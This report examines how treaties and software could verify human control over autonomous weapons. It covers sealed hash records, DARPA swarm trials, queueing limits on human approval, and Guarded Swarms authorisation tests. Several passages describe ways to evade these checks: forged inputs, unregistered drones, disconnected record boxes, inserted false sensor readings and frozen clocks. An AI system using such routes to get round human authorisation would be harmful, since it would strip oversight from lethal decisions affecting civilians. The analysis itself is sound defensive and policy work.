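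In November an aid group reports that a robot killed a farmer on the depot road that night. The organisation finds a shot at the right time in the robot's list and requests the record. The army hands over the file, an inspector computes its hash, and all 64 characters match. The command came before the shot, and the copy on the robot shows that the robot was in contact with her console. The video shows that the long object was a hoe.

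The army has shown that a person ordered the attack, and investigators can judge her mistake from the picture she saw. If the army had cut out the seconds in which the hoe was clearly visible, the hash would not have matched. If it had claimed to have lost the file, the organisation could have proved that the file once existed, but not what it contained. The treaty would have to penalise unexplained losses to deter armies from hiding their most embarrassing files this way.

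In this example, one second separates the command from the shot, so a two-second error in either clock could make a lawful attack look autonomous or hide an autonomous one. Inspectors would need to test the clocks as well as the boxes.

### When inspectors may ask for a record

In the 2013 plan, inspectors could request a record only if they had enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack. Altmann's later version would also let them choose attacks at random. In both cases they would wait until the information no longer mattered to the fighting, which Altmann expects to take months but probably not much more than a year.

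Random requests make cheating risky even when there are no witnesses. If a share f of the deposited records would fail an inspection, and inspectors open m of them at random from a large number, their chance of finding at least one bad record is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If 2% of the records are bad, inspectors have a 64% chance of finding at least one with 50 requests and a 95% chance with 150. These figures hold only if inspectors recognise a bad record when they open it, and they cover only attacks for which the army deposited a code.

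### What a matching record cannot prove

A match proves that someone sent the command from that console, but Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove who did. Officers can lend each other their keys, and a camera pointed at the operator's hands doesn't show her face.

A match also doesn't prove that the operator thought about the decision. An officer who approved each name on Lavender's list in 20 seconds could have left perfect records, though inspectors could learn from them how long she took and what she looked at. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and to hold fire if she cannot. At the depot, inspectors could therefore ask whether the lieutenant had a clear enough picture to judge for herself, or only the label "armed person" and a score of 0.87.

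The most serious gap is that an army could attack without leaving a record, either by using an unregistered robot or by disconnecting the glass box between inspections. Inspectors would then need evidence that does not come from the army. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human and for large groups of drones that adapt to events together. For swarms, Altmann also suggests counting the sub-swarms that act independently and estimating how many operators they would need. If 40 sub-swarms attacked separate targets at once and one person could direct four, the army should be able to produce records from ten operators.

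Wreckage can also provide evidence. A downed drone that cannot receive remote commands was very probably operating by itself, while one without an AI chip probably was not. But Kallenborn warns that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and that drones on pre-programmed GPS routes can look like an autonomous swarm. These clues work best as grounds for requesting a record. If a drone's wreckage lies beside a bombed house and the treaty organisation has no code for the attack, the state has to explain the missing code.

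### Military secrecy

An enemy who obtained an army's engagement records could learn how its operators choose targets and how well its sensors work. Gubrud and Altmann reply that the records stay with the army, and that anyone who stole the organisation's database would find only "strings of gibberish". But the database also holds a time stamp for each hash, from which a thief could learn how many attacks an army made each night and when they began. The army could reduce this risk by putting the exact time inside the sealed record and depositing hashes in daily batches, but inspectors would then find it harder to match a hash to a witness's report.

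Waiting several months to release a video protects a battle plan better than it protects the secrets of a robot's camera. If a robot stays in service for 15 years, a video released after one year still reveals what the robot can and cannot see at night. Perry and Zhukov propose a partial solution, zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state prove that hidden data obey a rule without revealing the data. In their scheme, a state can prove that it has not moved a warhead to a forbidden location without saying where the warhead is. An army might similarly prove that a valid command came before every shot. No such proof could show whether the figure on the road was a farmer, so someone would still have to watch the video of a disputed killing. Inspectors could do so in a secure room in the attacking country.

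### False inputs and changed software

A hash protects a false record just as well as a true one. An army could show its operator a staged video, or build a device that pressed "approve" for her, and then seal the false record. The glass box makes this harder by sealing the record moments after the command, so the army would have to prepare its forgery before the attack. It would also have to make the robot's data match the console's.

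Perry and Zhukov face the same problem, since their proofs work only if the warhead databases are accurate. They argue that states have strong reasons to keep accurate databases, because false entries could cause a state to lose track of a weapon and foreign satellites might expose the lie. This argument is weaker for attacks, because an army can recount its warheads later, but gunfire is over in seconds and the army may be the only party that filmed it.

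Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper from the Centres for European Policy Network, describe how an enemy might also deceive sensors or corrupt training data so that an officer formally approves an attack she would otherwise refuse. A sealed record would not prevent this, but its raw data could help investigators discover the deception.

Changed software is less of a problem for this scheme, because the scheme doesn't depend on the robot's software staying the same after an inspection. It does depend on the software in the glass box, which inspectors can compare with the published version when they visit. The box on the robot can also detect a shot without any signal from the weapon's computer. A skilled army might still find a way around the scheme between visits. Altmann writes that researchers have yet to study cheating systematically, so claims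 that the records are tamper-proof are premature.

### The cost of sealing cheap drones

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. Armies already routinely record remote-controlled attacks, and the necessary software is widely used.

This is convincing for a large drone that returns to base, but less so for small drones that fly into their targets. Kallenborn writes that both Ukraine and Russia have built and fielded more than a million drones. Computing a hash takes very little computing power, but registering and inspecting a million glass boxes would require a large organisation. For drones that destroy themselves, Altmann proposes sending the data to the control station before the attack and computing both hashes there. Inspectors would then have far fewer boxes to visit, and Ukraine's collection of strike video suggests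 that an army can store the footage. But both sides of the record would depend on the station, and jamming could cut off the data from the last seconds before impact.

### Are limits worth having if rivals refuse them?

Küsters and Conradie argue that Western limits on military AI are "only strategically defensible" if states can verify each other's compliance. They write that a promise is credible only if the state that makes it has the means and the incentive to keep it, and its rivals can check that it does. Rivals who cannot check have no reason to change their own behaviour. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk, but keeping it still puts an army at a disadvantage, because it waits for human review while its enemy doesn't. Verification need not be perfect, only reliable enough to deter cheating. Random requests for records might deter it for attacks with a deposited code.

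Küsters and Conradie do not conclude that a state may drop its limits if its rivals have none. The law of war forbids unlawful attacks on civilians whatever the enemy does, and they add that targeting errors waste munitions and lose allies. They think verification makes limits easier to defend politically at home, but that the legal duty exists without it.

Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban includes any compliance measures. The case for inspection is much stronger for autonomous weapons, because an army whose robots fire without waiting for a person may win a fight against one whose robots wait, whereas a state gives up little by renouncing expanding bullets.

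Inspection also requires the consent of the states that matter most. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration on responsible military AI at a 2026 summit in Spain. Uppsala University (2026) argues that verification has depended on mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability, and that these conditions arose late in the Cold War and ended when post-Soviet optimism collapsed. Sealed records reduce the trust required, but a government must still let foreigners inspect boxes on its weapons. Altmann regards political will as the main problem. He hopes that governments will see a ban as serving their own security. A state that complied could also use its records to refute false accusations.

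### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

Küsters and Conradie want the European Union to make tamper-proof targeting logs a minimum condition for using AI in attacks. They would ban any system whose actions investigators cannot trace to a human decision, a test that avoids the long dispute over how to define autonomy. Member states would also have to report targeting errors to a shared, anonymised database, similar to Europe's system for civil aviation. The EU's AI Act excludes military uses, so these proposals would require a new regulation or a change to the act.

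The UN expert group has debated a looser requirement. In January, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that negotiators had deleted a call for the weapons' effects to be "traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. By July traceability was back in the draft. According to a United Nations transcript, Mexico welcomed it because it would support meaningful human control and accountability.

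Traceability alone would not give inspectors access to any evidence. The draft that the CCW GGE on LAWS published in December 2025 tells states to maintain effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting possible violations, but it doesn't require them to record each attack or let outsiders examine the evidence. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the convention's member states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, which may or may not be binding. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegates chose the word "develop" because some objected to "negotiate".

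Voluntary measures have gone slightly further on paper. heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a conference document, apparently from the summit in Spain, with a request that states record decisions so that accountability for automated weapons remains traceable. Altmann suggests that states could also use sealed records before any treaty exists. Each would deposit its hashes with an intermediary that both sides trusted, and the intermediary would confirm on request that a released recording was authentic. Computer scientists could build the glass boxes in simulation and look for ways to cheat. States could later test real hardware together, as Britain and Norway have done for nuclear verification.

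## DARPA's trials with one commander and a hundred robots

Altmann's method of checking swarms works only if inspectors know how many robots one person can direct. DARPA tested this in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. By the end, a single commander could send about a hundred drones and ground robots, some of them simulated, through a mock town. The commander gave the swarm tasks, such as searching a building, but did not approve each simulated attack. One person would soon run out of time to approve attacks one by one.

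### The swarm at Fort Campbell

DARPA designed OFFSET for small infantry units in cities and held six field exercises after the programme began in 2017, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). Cole (2019), in *As military robots gain traction, ethical-use guidelines emerge*, gives the goal as up to 250 small vehicles for soldiers on foot. A programme representative quoted by MilitaryLeak (2021) did not want the swarm to need 100 to 250 soldiers with joysticks. Besides scouting, the swarm was meant to provide firepower and "precision effects", which Mother Jones (2018) reported were among DARPA's stated aims.

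The last exercise took place in November 2021 at a training town at Fort Campbell. The U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* quotes an estimate that scouting the town on foot would take more than a company of soldiers. Two contractor teams, one led by Raytheon BBN and the other by Northrop Grumman, brought swarms. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe the Raytheon team's swarm, which they helped build.

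Its robots cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, and its drones could fly for 10 to 20 minutes on one battery. They looked for printed square codes that DARPA had fixed to walls, roofs and boxes. Each code stood for something the swarm might meet in a real town, such as a noncombatant, an enemy fighter, a bomb or a wanted leader. When a camera read a code, software looked up its meaning in a table. A robot could then "neutralise" an enemy by Bluetooth at close range, and some enemies could neutralise the robot in the same way.

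### What the commander ordered and what the robots did

The commander stood in a room out of sight of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in phases. In a typical plan, the swarm searched the outsides of the buildings, used what it had found to locate the wanted leader, and then secured him. The commander started each phase with a signal and could add orders, called tactics, during the mission. Adams told engineers.scot (2024) that this resembles a quarterback choosing a play and making minor adjustments.

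| Task | The commander | The software |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a building | Picks the building and orders "Surveil" | Chooses nearby robots with the right cameras |
| Reaching it | Nothing, unless a robot is stuck | Plans each route and steers around obstacles |
| Clearing a traffic jam | Can order a "Nudge", a stop or a return to base | Tries to find a new route first |
| Keeping the search going | Nothing | Replaces a drone whose battery is low |
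| Responding to a code | Can send robots with the right equipment | Identifies the code and triggers the robot's response |

The commander could also choose the robots for a task individually, but this took much longer. On one day, a single order was meant to send out nearly sixty robots, and choosing them individually would have required checking each robot's battery, equipment and position.

Adams and colleagues describe no separate step in which the commander approved each simulated attack. Some attacks did need close human attention, because certain enemies could be neutralised only by several robots acting together. A commander might spend minutes moving those robots into range, but the printed code had already identified the enemy.

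### How hard the commanders worked

Two commanders, both developers of the system, usually took turns over shifts of one to three and a half hours. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise around them. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate several kinds of workload and combined them into a score from 0 to 100. Adams and colleagues treated a score of 60 or more as overload.

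They obtained 12,181 usable scores from 12 shifts, with an average of about 47. Of these scores, 377 showed overload, which is 3.1% (the paper gives 3.2%). Overload came in bursts, and the causes of the longest ones are informative:

| Episode | What the commander was doing | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, with important visitors watching | Launching most of the swarm at once and freeing blocked robots | 16% of scores over 35 minutes; longest spell 2 min 10 s |
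| Later in the same shift | Working out which robots were active, neutralised or short of battery | 3 min 35 s |
| 17 November | Trying to issue orders while the network kept failing | 4 min 15 s |

In all of these episodes, the commanders were trying to find out what the swarm was doing or to make it do something, not deciding whether to attack someone. One of them recalled feeling "red lined" when the software could not choose robots automatically. On another occasion, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and he described the team as "flying blind". A commander relying on such late reports could not safely grant a firing permit, because the person in the picture might have left and the robot might be on another street.

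The study supports, with some reservations, the claim that a trained person can direct a large swarm. In the main shifts with one commander, the team had 81 to 93 physical robots available. The commander on 16 November deployed 103 different vehicles, but only after the team added 30 simulated ones. Four of the 12 shifts took place in a hotel conference room with simulated robots only. The largest physical swarm, 140 robots, had two commanders. Both commanders knew the system far better than an ordinary soldier would after a training course.

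Adams and colleagues also could not measure visual workload, the kind that matters most for a permit, because the headset had no eye tracker. They instead used an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. One commander rated vision as the largest part of his workload, at 35%. But stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort, so the true scores could have been higher or lower. A commander who had to study a picture before every attack would have spent much more time looking, and the study cannot show how much more of this work one person could manage.

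Such a commander might not have had a picture to study. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, the network was slow and robots often lost contact. Inside buildings, the robots had no contact at all. If a rule had required a person to see each target before it was attacked, robots indoors could not have attacked anyone.

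### The Navy's swarm boats

The US Navy had faced the same problem in August 2014, when it tested uncrewed boats on the James River in Virginia. The Office of Naval Research announced in *The Future Is Now* (2014) that such boats could now "swarm" on hostile vessels. One sailor oversaw 13 of them as they escorted a ship, according to Breaking Defense. When a suspicious boat approached, the sailor ordered the five most capable boats to stop it. Those five shared sensor data, planned their own courses and blocked its path, while the other eight stayed with the ship. Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, who led the research office, said the manoeuvre had previously needed 40 people, according to Defense One's *Inside the Navy’s Secret Swarm Robot Experiment* (2014).

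No boat fired a weapon. Klunder said that a human would always designate the target and decide on its destruction. But a spokesman for his office told Breaking Defense that the trial had not studied how this would work under the rules of engagement. The Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016) describes a later test of boats patrolling together under remote supervision, which again concerned where the boats went.

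The boats carried machine guns, and one sailor cannot aim several at once. Breaking Defense suggests that the sailor could pick the target and let the boats aim and fire. Paul Scharre, a researcher on military technology, defended this division of work in the same article. He thought a machine could decide whether to turn left or right on the way to a target, but that a person must control which target to strike. The sailor on the James River had one suspicious boat to deal with, and Scharre asked how many people a navy would need if enemies came from several directions at once.

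### How many requests one person can answer

General John Murray, who led the US Army's Futures Command, asked an audience at West Point whether a person could make a hundred individual decisions about which robots in a swarm to engage. That depends on how often requests arrive and how long each one takes to review.

Suppose that N robots each send r requests an hour and that the human manager needs s hours to review one. Every hour then brings N × r requests, which contain N × r × s hours of work. She can keep up only if

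N × r × s < 1

If 100 robots each send two requests an hour and each review takes 30 seconds, the commander has 100 × 2 × (30/3600) = 1.67 hours of review to do every hour. She would receive 200 requests an hour and could answer 120, so the backlog would grow by 80 an hour. After the first hour, a new request would wait 40 minutes. With 40 robots, she would have 0.67 hours of review per hour and could keep up.

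Keeping up does not mean answering at once. In the simplest queue model, requests arrive at random, review times also vary at random, and she takes requests in order. The average time from a request to her answer is then

W = s / (1 − N × r × s)

| Robots | N × r × s | Average time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.33 | 45 seconds |
| 40 | 0.67 | 90 seconds |
| 50 | 0.83 | 3 minutes |
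| 55 | 0.92 | 6 minutes |
| 59 | 0.98 | 30 minutes |
| 100 | 1.67 | Grows without end |

As an army adds robots, the delay rises slowly at first and then very steeply, so an army that kept adding them until the manager was fully occupied would have far too many. Even with 40 robots, a request waits an average of 60 seconds before a 30-second review. A person walking at five kilometres an hour covers about 125 metres in those 90 seconds. The manager therefore needs a live picture when she opens the request, as well as the one the robot took when it sent the request.

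The figures of two requests and 30 seconds are illustrations, and a real battle could be much worse because requests from a swarm do not arrive independently. If twenty robots turn into the same street and find the same group of armed men, the commander may receive twenty requests within a second, and the last would wait almost ten minutes even if she had nothing else to do. Software could shorten the queue by combining requests about the same men, but it would have to identify the men correctly.

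The manager can also clear the queue by checking each request less carefully. To keep up with 100 robots, she would have to spend less than 18 seconds on each one. One of Lavender's users reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, even though he had no queue to keep up with. The workload from a swarm can therefore lead a conscientious officer to give similarly cursory approvals.

### Fan-out and what it leaves out

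Roboticists use a related formula, called fan-out, to estimate how many robots one person can handle:

fan-out = 1 + NT / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person then has to spend on it. While one robot works alone, the person can attend to NT/IT others. If each robot needs 30 seconds of attention after every 29.5 minutes alone, the person can attend to 59 others, for a fan-out of 60. The queue also reaches its limit at 60 robots, because both calculations assume the person is busy every second.

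Fan-out assumes that the robots take turns, so it leaves out the time they spend waiting for the manager. At 59 robots, the average request would take half an hour. The basic formula also omits the time she needs to reorient herself when she switches robots. If she needs 15 seconds to work out which street she is looking at before each 30-second review, the limit drops from 60 robots to 40. Fan-out also doesn't account for the quality of her decisions.

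Earlier research gave reason to doubt that one person could direct a hundred robots. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier studies, workload rose with the number of ground robots and performance often suffered. OFFSET addressed this by letting the commander direct robots in groups. One order to search a building might occupy ten drones for several minutes, so the time spent giving it was spread over all ten. Requiring a permit for each shot removes that advantage, since the commander must attend separately to every robot that finds a target.

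### Ways of commanding a swarm

In *Swarm Robotics*, a study from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) accept that human control has to move towards the group. They regard direct control of each robot in a swarm as impossible and counterproductive. They distinguish the orders people give from how a swarm distributes the tasks and coordinates its robots as they work. In their view, communication between machines does not inevitably remove human control, but they found few studies of how people could exercise it effectively.

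The choice of structure affects where an army can put a firing permit. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) describes four structures, and the last column below shows how each applies to permits.

| Structure | How the swarm divides its work | What this means for a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Central control | One leader commands every robot | The leader can collect requests and pass on answers, but the swarm depends on it |
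| Hierarchy | Orders pass down through several layers | Permits and refusals take longer to reach the robots |
| Consensus | Robots vote or bid for tasks | The permit must name the target, because nobody knows in advance which robot will attack |
| Emergence | Each robot reacts to its neighbours | No robot holds a group plan that a person could approve, so each weapon needs its own lock |

A central program called the dispatcher assigned many of the tasks in the Raytheon team's swarm. Verbruggen notes that many roboticists would not call such a system a swarm. Central control makes behaviour easier to plan in advance, so the OFFSET results may not apply to a decentralised swarm. An army might prefer a decentralised swarm because it needs less contact with its operator and has no single leader for an enemy to destroy. But the features that help it survive jamming also make it harder to supervise.

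Operators can influence a swarm by switching between prepared behaviours, changing settings such as the distance between robots, steering one robot that the others follow, or placing virtual beacons that attract or repel the group. Verbruggen expects prepared "playbooks" to be the most common method in battle. Playbooks are easy to use, but they reflect what their designers expected, so an operator may find that no play fits what she wants the swarm to do.

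The other methods work indirectly. A person changes one robot or one setting, and the group's behaviour follows from many interactions she cannot see. Engineers can test every robot against its specification and still not know how the group will behave. Verbruggen cites researchers who think it may be hard to abort a mission once such a swarm is acting dangerously. A refusal should therefore disable each robot's weapon directly, because an order to regroup or turn away might take too long or have the wrong effect.

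### Chung's argument for leaving the swarm alone

Timothy Chung, who managed OFFSET at DARPA, argued that human intervention can make a swarm perform worse. When a swarm is attacked from several directions, for instance, people may react too slowly. He said DARPA designed its exercises partly to find out when an operator should make decisions for the robots.

Evidence about movement supports him. The commanders at Fort Campbell usually waited for blocked robots to find their own way out. On the day the visitors came, the commander stepped in early to get the swarm moving, and overload followed within minutes. Swarm researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". Verbruggen gives the example of a swarm that has partly broken up. Repeated orders to regroup can scatter it further, because each order arrives while the robots are still responding to the last.

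The argument is much weaker for attacks, because refusing a shot doesn't change the swarm's formation and so need not disrupt it the way a badly timed order to move does. The exercises also avoided the hardest part of the decision, which is identifying the target. Chung said the project assumed that recognition software would become reliable enough to trust, and the printed codes made identification reliable from the start. Adams and colleagues warn that a system that had to recognise real people and objects, which carry no codes, could make false identifications and increase the commander's workload.

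Whether the robots "do better" also depends on what an exercise measures. If it measured only speed, a swarm that found the wanted leader five minutes sooner but shot a family on the way would look successful. Chung's case is strongest for defence against incoming missiles and weak for a swarm that searches a street and could hold its fire.

### Four scopes for a swarm permit

If an army wants more robots than one person can supervise shot by shot, it can make each permit cover more than one shot. The table continues the example of 100 robots that send 200 requests an hour. It assumes that robots fire an average of four bursts at each target, which gives 50 targets an hour.

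| Scope | What the manager decides | What she no longer judges | Her workload (N × r × s, or its equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shot | Whether to fire this burst now | Nothing about this shot | 1.67 at 30 seconds per shot |
| Each target | Whether to attack this person or vehicle | Whether the target is still lawful after the first burst | 0.83 at one minute per target |
| A group of five | Whether to attack these five together | Each member separately | 0.17 at one minute per group |
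| An area for a limited time | Which kinds of target robots may attack, where and until when | The actual people or objects | Almost nothing after the first decision |

If the manager has to permit each shot, she can notice between shots that a wounded man has dropped his rifle or that a child has run towards him. If one permit covers the whole target, the robot may keep firing until its software detects that the target is down. With an abort button and a live picture she could still exercise some of that judgement, but only by spending the time she saved on approvals watching the attack, and she could not watch several attacks at once. A safer permit could cover one short attack and lapse if the target fell, moved indoors or disappeared from view.

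A group permit carries a different risk, because a description that fits most of the group may be wrong about one man. If the manager spent a minute on each of the five people, her workload would return to 0.83, the same as for separate targets. A group permit therefore saves time mainly by letting her look less closely at each person.

Unlike five separate permits, a single request could show her the combined danger to everyone in a nearby house. It might be best to combine the two approaches, with a picture of each person and one estimate of the total harm.

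With an area permit, the manager, like the lieutenant at dusk, cannot know who will come down the road. A shorter time limit gives only limited protection, because a family can enter an approved street five minutes after the permit begins.

The manager can still use an area permit to limit the number of attacks, exclude houses, and require a new decision when a civilian enters the area. Software that refuses to release a weapon without a valid permit could enforce these limits. However, the requirement for a new decision works only if the robots can detect the civilian, which is the ability the manager was supposed to check.

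### More managers and better rules for the queue

Adding people is the simplest way to keep narrow permits. With k managers, the condition becomes N × r × s < k, so two managers could keep up with the 100 robots that overwhelmed one manager. If the two take requests from a single queue, the same model gives an average of about 98 seconds from request to answer. A third manager would reduce this to about 37 seconds.

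The two commanders at Fort Campbell instead split the town, one taking the west and the other the east. If each manager handled requests from the 50 robots in her half, the average delay would be three minutes, nearly twice as long as with a shared queue, because one manager might be idle while the other had a backlog. But a manager who stays with the same streets can learn who lives there and which doorway leads to a school. That knowledge may be worth the extra delay when the decision to fire isn't urgent.

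Splitting command between two people also creates extra work. One commander told Adams and colleagues that the split had lowered his workload, but the other felt that his had risen because he had to explain what he was doing and work out whose orders had caused events near the boundary. Neither could see the other's orders until they had gone out. In an armed swarm, two managers could each approve an attack on the same house without knowing about the other's permit. The shared information system should show both managers the requests under review and the permits already granted, and let either of them stop an attack.

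Priority rules can put urgent requests first, so a request from a robot under fire might go ahead of one about a parked truck, which might wait several minutes. The rules could also give more time to requests with weak evidence or with houses nearby. But they cannot increase the number of requests a person can review. In the example with 100 robots, at least 80 of the 200 requests an hour would still go unanswered.

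What happens to those 80 requests matters more than their order. If a request lapses after two minutes and silence counts as refusal, the queue stops growing and the swarm attacks less often. Lawful targets will escape, but nobody is killed merely because the manager was too busy to answer. If silence counts as approval, the lowest-ranked requests go through without review, including any that the software ranked low by mistake. An army under pressure will be tempted to count silence as approval, particularly when robots are being destroyed while they wait.

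It could also arm fewer robots, since only those that can ask to fire count towards N. With 40 armed robots and 60 scouts, the result would fall to 0.67 if each armed robot still sent two requests an hour. But the scouts would probably find more targets for the armed robots. If each armed robot sent four requests an hour, one manager spending 30 seconds on each request could keep up with no more than 29 armed robots.

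## Guarded Swarms and other software that builds in the permit

A permit limited to one street or two minutes protects nobody unless software in the swarm enforces it. Computer scientists in Germany and Italy have designed a system called Guarded Swarms, meant to create a mission only after someone has authorised it. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, August 2026) describes the design, and *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, November 2026) reports simulated tests of it. The example swarm defends a stretch of coast by flying out to intercept small drones. The simulated vehicles carried sensors but no weapons, so the permit covered interception but not firing.

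### From a sensor reading to a mission

Each sensor reading enters the system as a token, a short data record with its source, time, confidence and lifetime. The reading no longer counts once its lifetime runs out. The tokens pass through a Petri net, a kind of flow chart in which a step can happen only when every token it needs is present. Programs called consultants interpret the readings, for example by labelling a radar track a possible drone. Supervisors authorise missions. Programs called workers turn missions into commands for individual vehicles and may not reason about the mission itself.

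The simulation had two drones, one ground vehicle and an intruder that flew in from the sea at six metres a second. The table shows the intruder's progress through an ordinary run, with average times since the first detection.

| Time | What happens | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Acoustic sensor hears something | Nothing depends on this reading |
| 6.8 s | Radio receiver picks up a likely drone link | |
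| 10.9 s | Radar detects a flying object | |
| 11.1 s | Software joins the radar and radio readings into a "candidate target" | The readings disagree or are more than 3 seconds apart |
| 12.0 s | Camera sees the object | |
| 12.2 s | Software joins the candidate and the camera reading into a "confirmed threat" | The two are more than 3 seconds apart |
| 12.2 s | Supervisor authorises a mission against this target | The supervisor refuses, or the threat record has expired |
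| At once | The nearest drone intercepts and the ground vehicle observes | A safety board blocks a dangerous movement |

The intruder spent most of the 12 seconds flying into range of the sensors. The supervisor added no delay because it was a script that approved immediately.

In the August paper, Borghoff and colleagues wrote that the authorisation step can represent human or policy oversight, which would allow a program to give the permit. The November version defines supervisors as human. An army that adopted the design would have to keep to that definition, because the software treats an authorisation the same way whether a person or a program issues it.

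### A permit that expires with its evidence

An authorisation names a target and lasts 15 seconds. The threat record for that target lasts 10 seconds from its latest confirmation. If tₖ is the time of that confirmation and tₐ the time of the authorisation, the software can release a mission at time t only if both refer to the same target and

tₖ ≤ t ≤ tₖ + 10 and tₐ ≤ t ≤ tₐ + 15

The threat record therefore releases nothing without an authorisation, and an authorisation cannot revive a record that has expired.

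This limits how long a supervisor can take to decide. The intruder was in the camera's view for about 8.5 seconds, so the threat record stayed valid for about 18.5 seconds after the first confirmation. Borghoff and colleagues delayed the approval by 0, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, with 20 runs for each delay. All 60 runs with a delay of up to 10 seconds led to a mission, and none of the 20 runs with a 20-second delay did.

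The lieutenant at the fuel depot took 48 seconds to approve the shot. Under these limits, her approval would count only if the robot had reconfirmed its target in the previous ten seconds. If the figure had walked behind a wall at 02:10:20, the request would have expired at 02:10:30.

Borghoff and colleagues suggest choosing the lifetime to suit the time a person is likely to need. But a longer lifetime lets her approve an attack based on older evidence. A camera that follows the target gives her more time without relying on older evidence, and the team lists steerable or additional cameras as a next step.

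The team also found a flaw in the record lifetimes that it has not yet fixed. The software dates a threat record from when it creates the record, not from the oldest reading behind it, so a record built on a two-second-old camera reading still lasts ten seconds. A supervisor could therefore release a mission based on a reading 12 seconds old. In that time the intruder would have flown 72 metres, and a person on foot would have walked about 17 metres, enough to reach a doorway.

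The system does not use up an authorisation when it acts on it, which would matter more for an armed swarm. As long as the authorisation is valid and the sensors keep confirming the threat, the software can issue repeated missions against the same target. An early version treated each mission as new and gave it to the nearest drone, so both drones chased the same intruder and collided. The team fixed this by assigning each target only once. If the drones had been armed, the same error could have turned one approval into several attacks. A weapon should cancel its firing permit when it fires, so that a person has to decide again before another burst.

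### Refusals, missed intruders and false evidence

Three sets of 20 runs tested whether the system would hold back when it should. In the first, the radio consultant labelled the contact as likely civilian traffic, which conflicted with the radar, and the software never formed a candidate. In the second, the camera reading arrived too late to count, so the candidate never became a confirmed threat. In the third, the software confirmed the threat an average of 43 times per run, but the supervisor refused. None of the 60 runs led to a mission. With 20 runs of each kind, the true failure rate for any one kind could still be as high as about 16%. Borghoff and colleagues describe the results as a check that their program follows its specification, not as proof that the guarantees always hold.

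The same strictness let intruders through. When the intruder came from behind or from far to the east, radar and radio detected it in all 40 runs, but the fixed camera never did, so the swarm never responded. An army could easily avoid such misses by dropping the camera requirement, but the supervisor would then approve missions on much weaker evidence.

In the runs with conflicting readings, the conflict came before any approval. It is harder to handle a contact that looks hostile when the supervisor approves the mission but civilian three seconds later. A released mission lasts ten seconds, so it could continue on evidence the supervisor would no longer accept. For a weapon, a contradictory reading should immediately suspend the permit and return the case to the supervisor who gave it.

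The permit also depends on the record being true. In another test, the team switched off the sensor programs and inserted matching radar, radio and camera readings of a drone that did not exist. The software confirmed the false threat in all 20 runs. The script approved ten and refused ten, and only the approved runs led to a mission. A real supervisor would have seen three sensors agree, so she would have needed evidence from outside the record, such as a report from a lookout on the beach, to tell that the threat was false.

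### The hardware veto does not check the permit

In the full design, each vehicle has an analogue safety board, a set of circuits between its controller and its motors. These circuits can block a dangerous command regardless of the software's output. In the simulation, a separate program stood in for the board and blocked commands when a vehicle was too close to an obstacle, tilted too far, low on battery or outside its altitude limits.

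The tests showed that the location of the veto is critical. When the team altered a drone's steering program to ignore the board, the drone hit a building in all ten runs. With an independent gate between that program and the autopilot, the drone stopped about six metres short of it in all ten.

But the board has no information about permits. When the team inserted a forged mission that skipped the supervisor, the software accepted it and sent the nearest drone towards a building. The board stopped the drone only because it was about to crash, so a forged mission over open water might have gone ahead.

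An armed robot would need another gate, on the weapon itself, that opened only for a valid permit. The gate would sit where Arkin put his governor but would check for a person's decision. It would also need a clock that an attacker could not reach. When the team froze the safety board's clock at a plausible time, the board kept treating sensors that had stopped reporting as reliable. A frozen clock could likewise cause the gate to accept an expired permit.

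All of this ran on one computer. The team still has to build a physical board and a console for human supervisors, whose decision times and workload a script cannot show. The tests also provide little evidence about large swarms, since only the step that assigns tasks ran with fleets of up to 16 vehicles.

### Approval by several officers

An army might not want to rely on one supervisor. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a scheme for tying AI systems of all kinds to the people legally responsible for them. A military planner would write the mission plan in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with rules that software can apply. A program called a legal interlock would check each proposed act against the rules, then allow it, block it or refer it to a named commander.

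For chosen types of attack, AULA can require approval from several officers. Each has a separately run interlock, and each interlock that allows the attack supplies part of a digital credential. Blycha and colleagues write in one place that every designated officer's interlock must allow the attack, and in another that a set number is enough. The choice matters. Suppose each officer approves 20% of wrong proposals and refuses 10% of correct ones, and that the officers judge independently:

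| Rule | Wrong attacks approved | Lawful attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 20% | 10% |
| Both of two | 4% | 19% |
| All of three | 0.8% | 27% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 3% |

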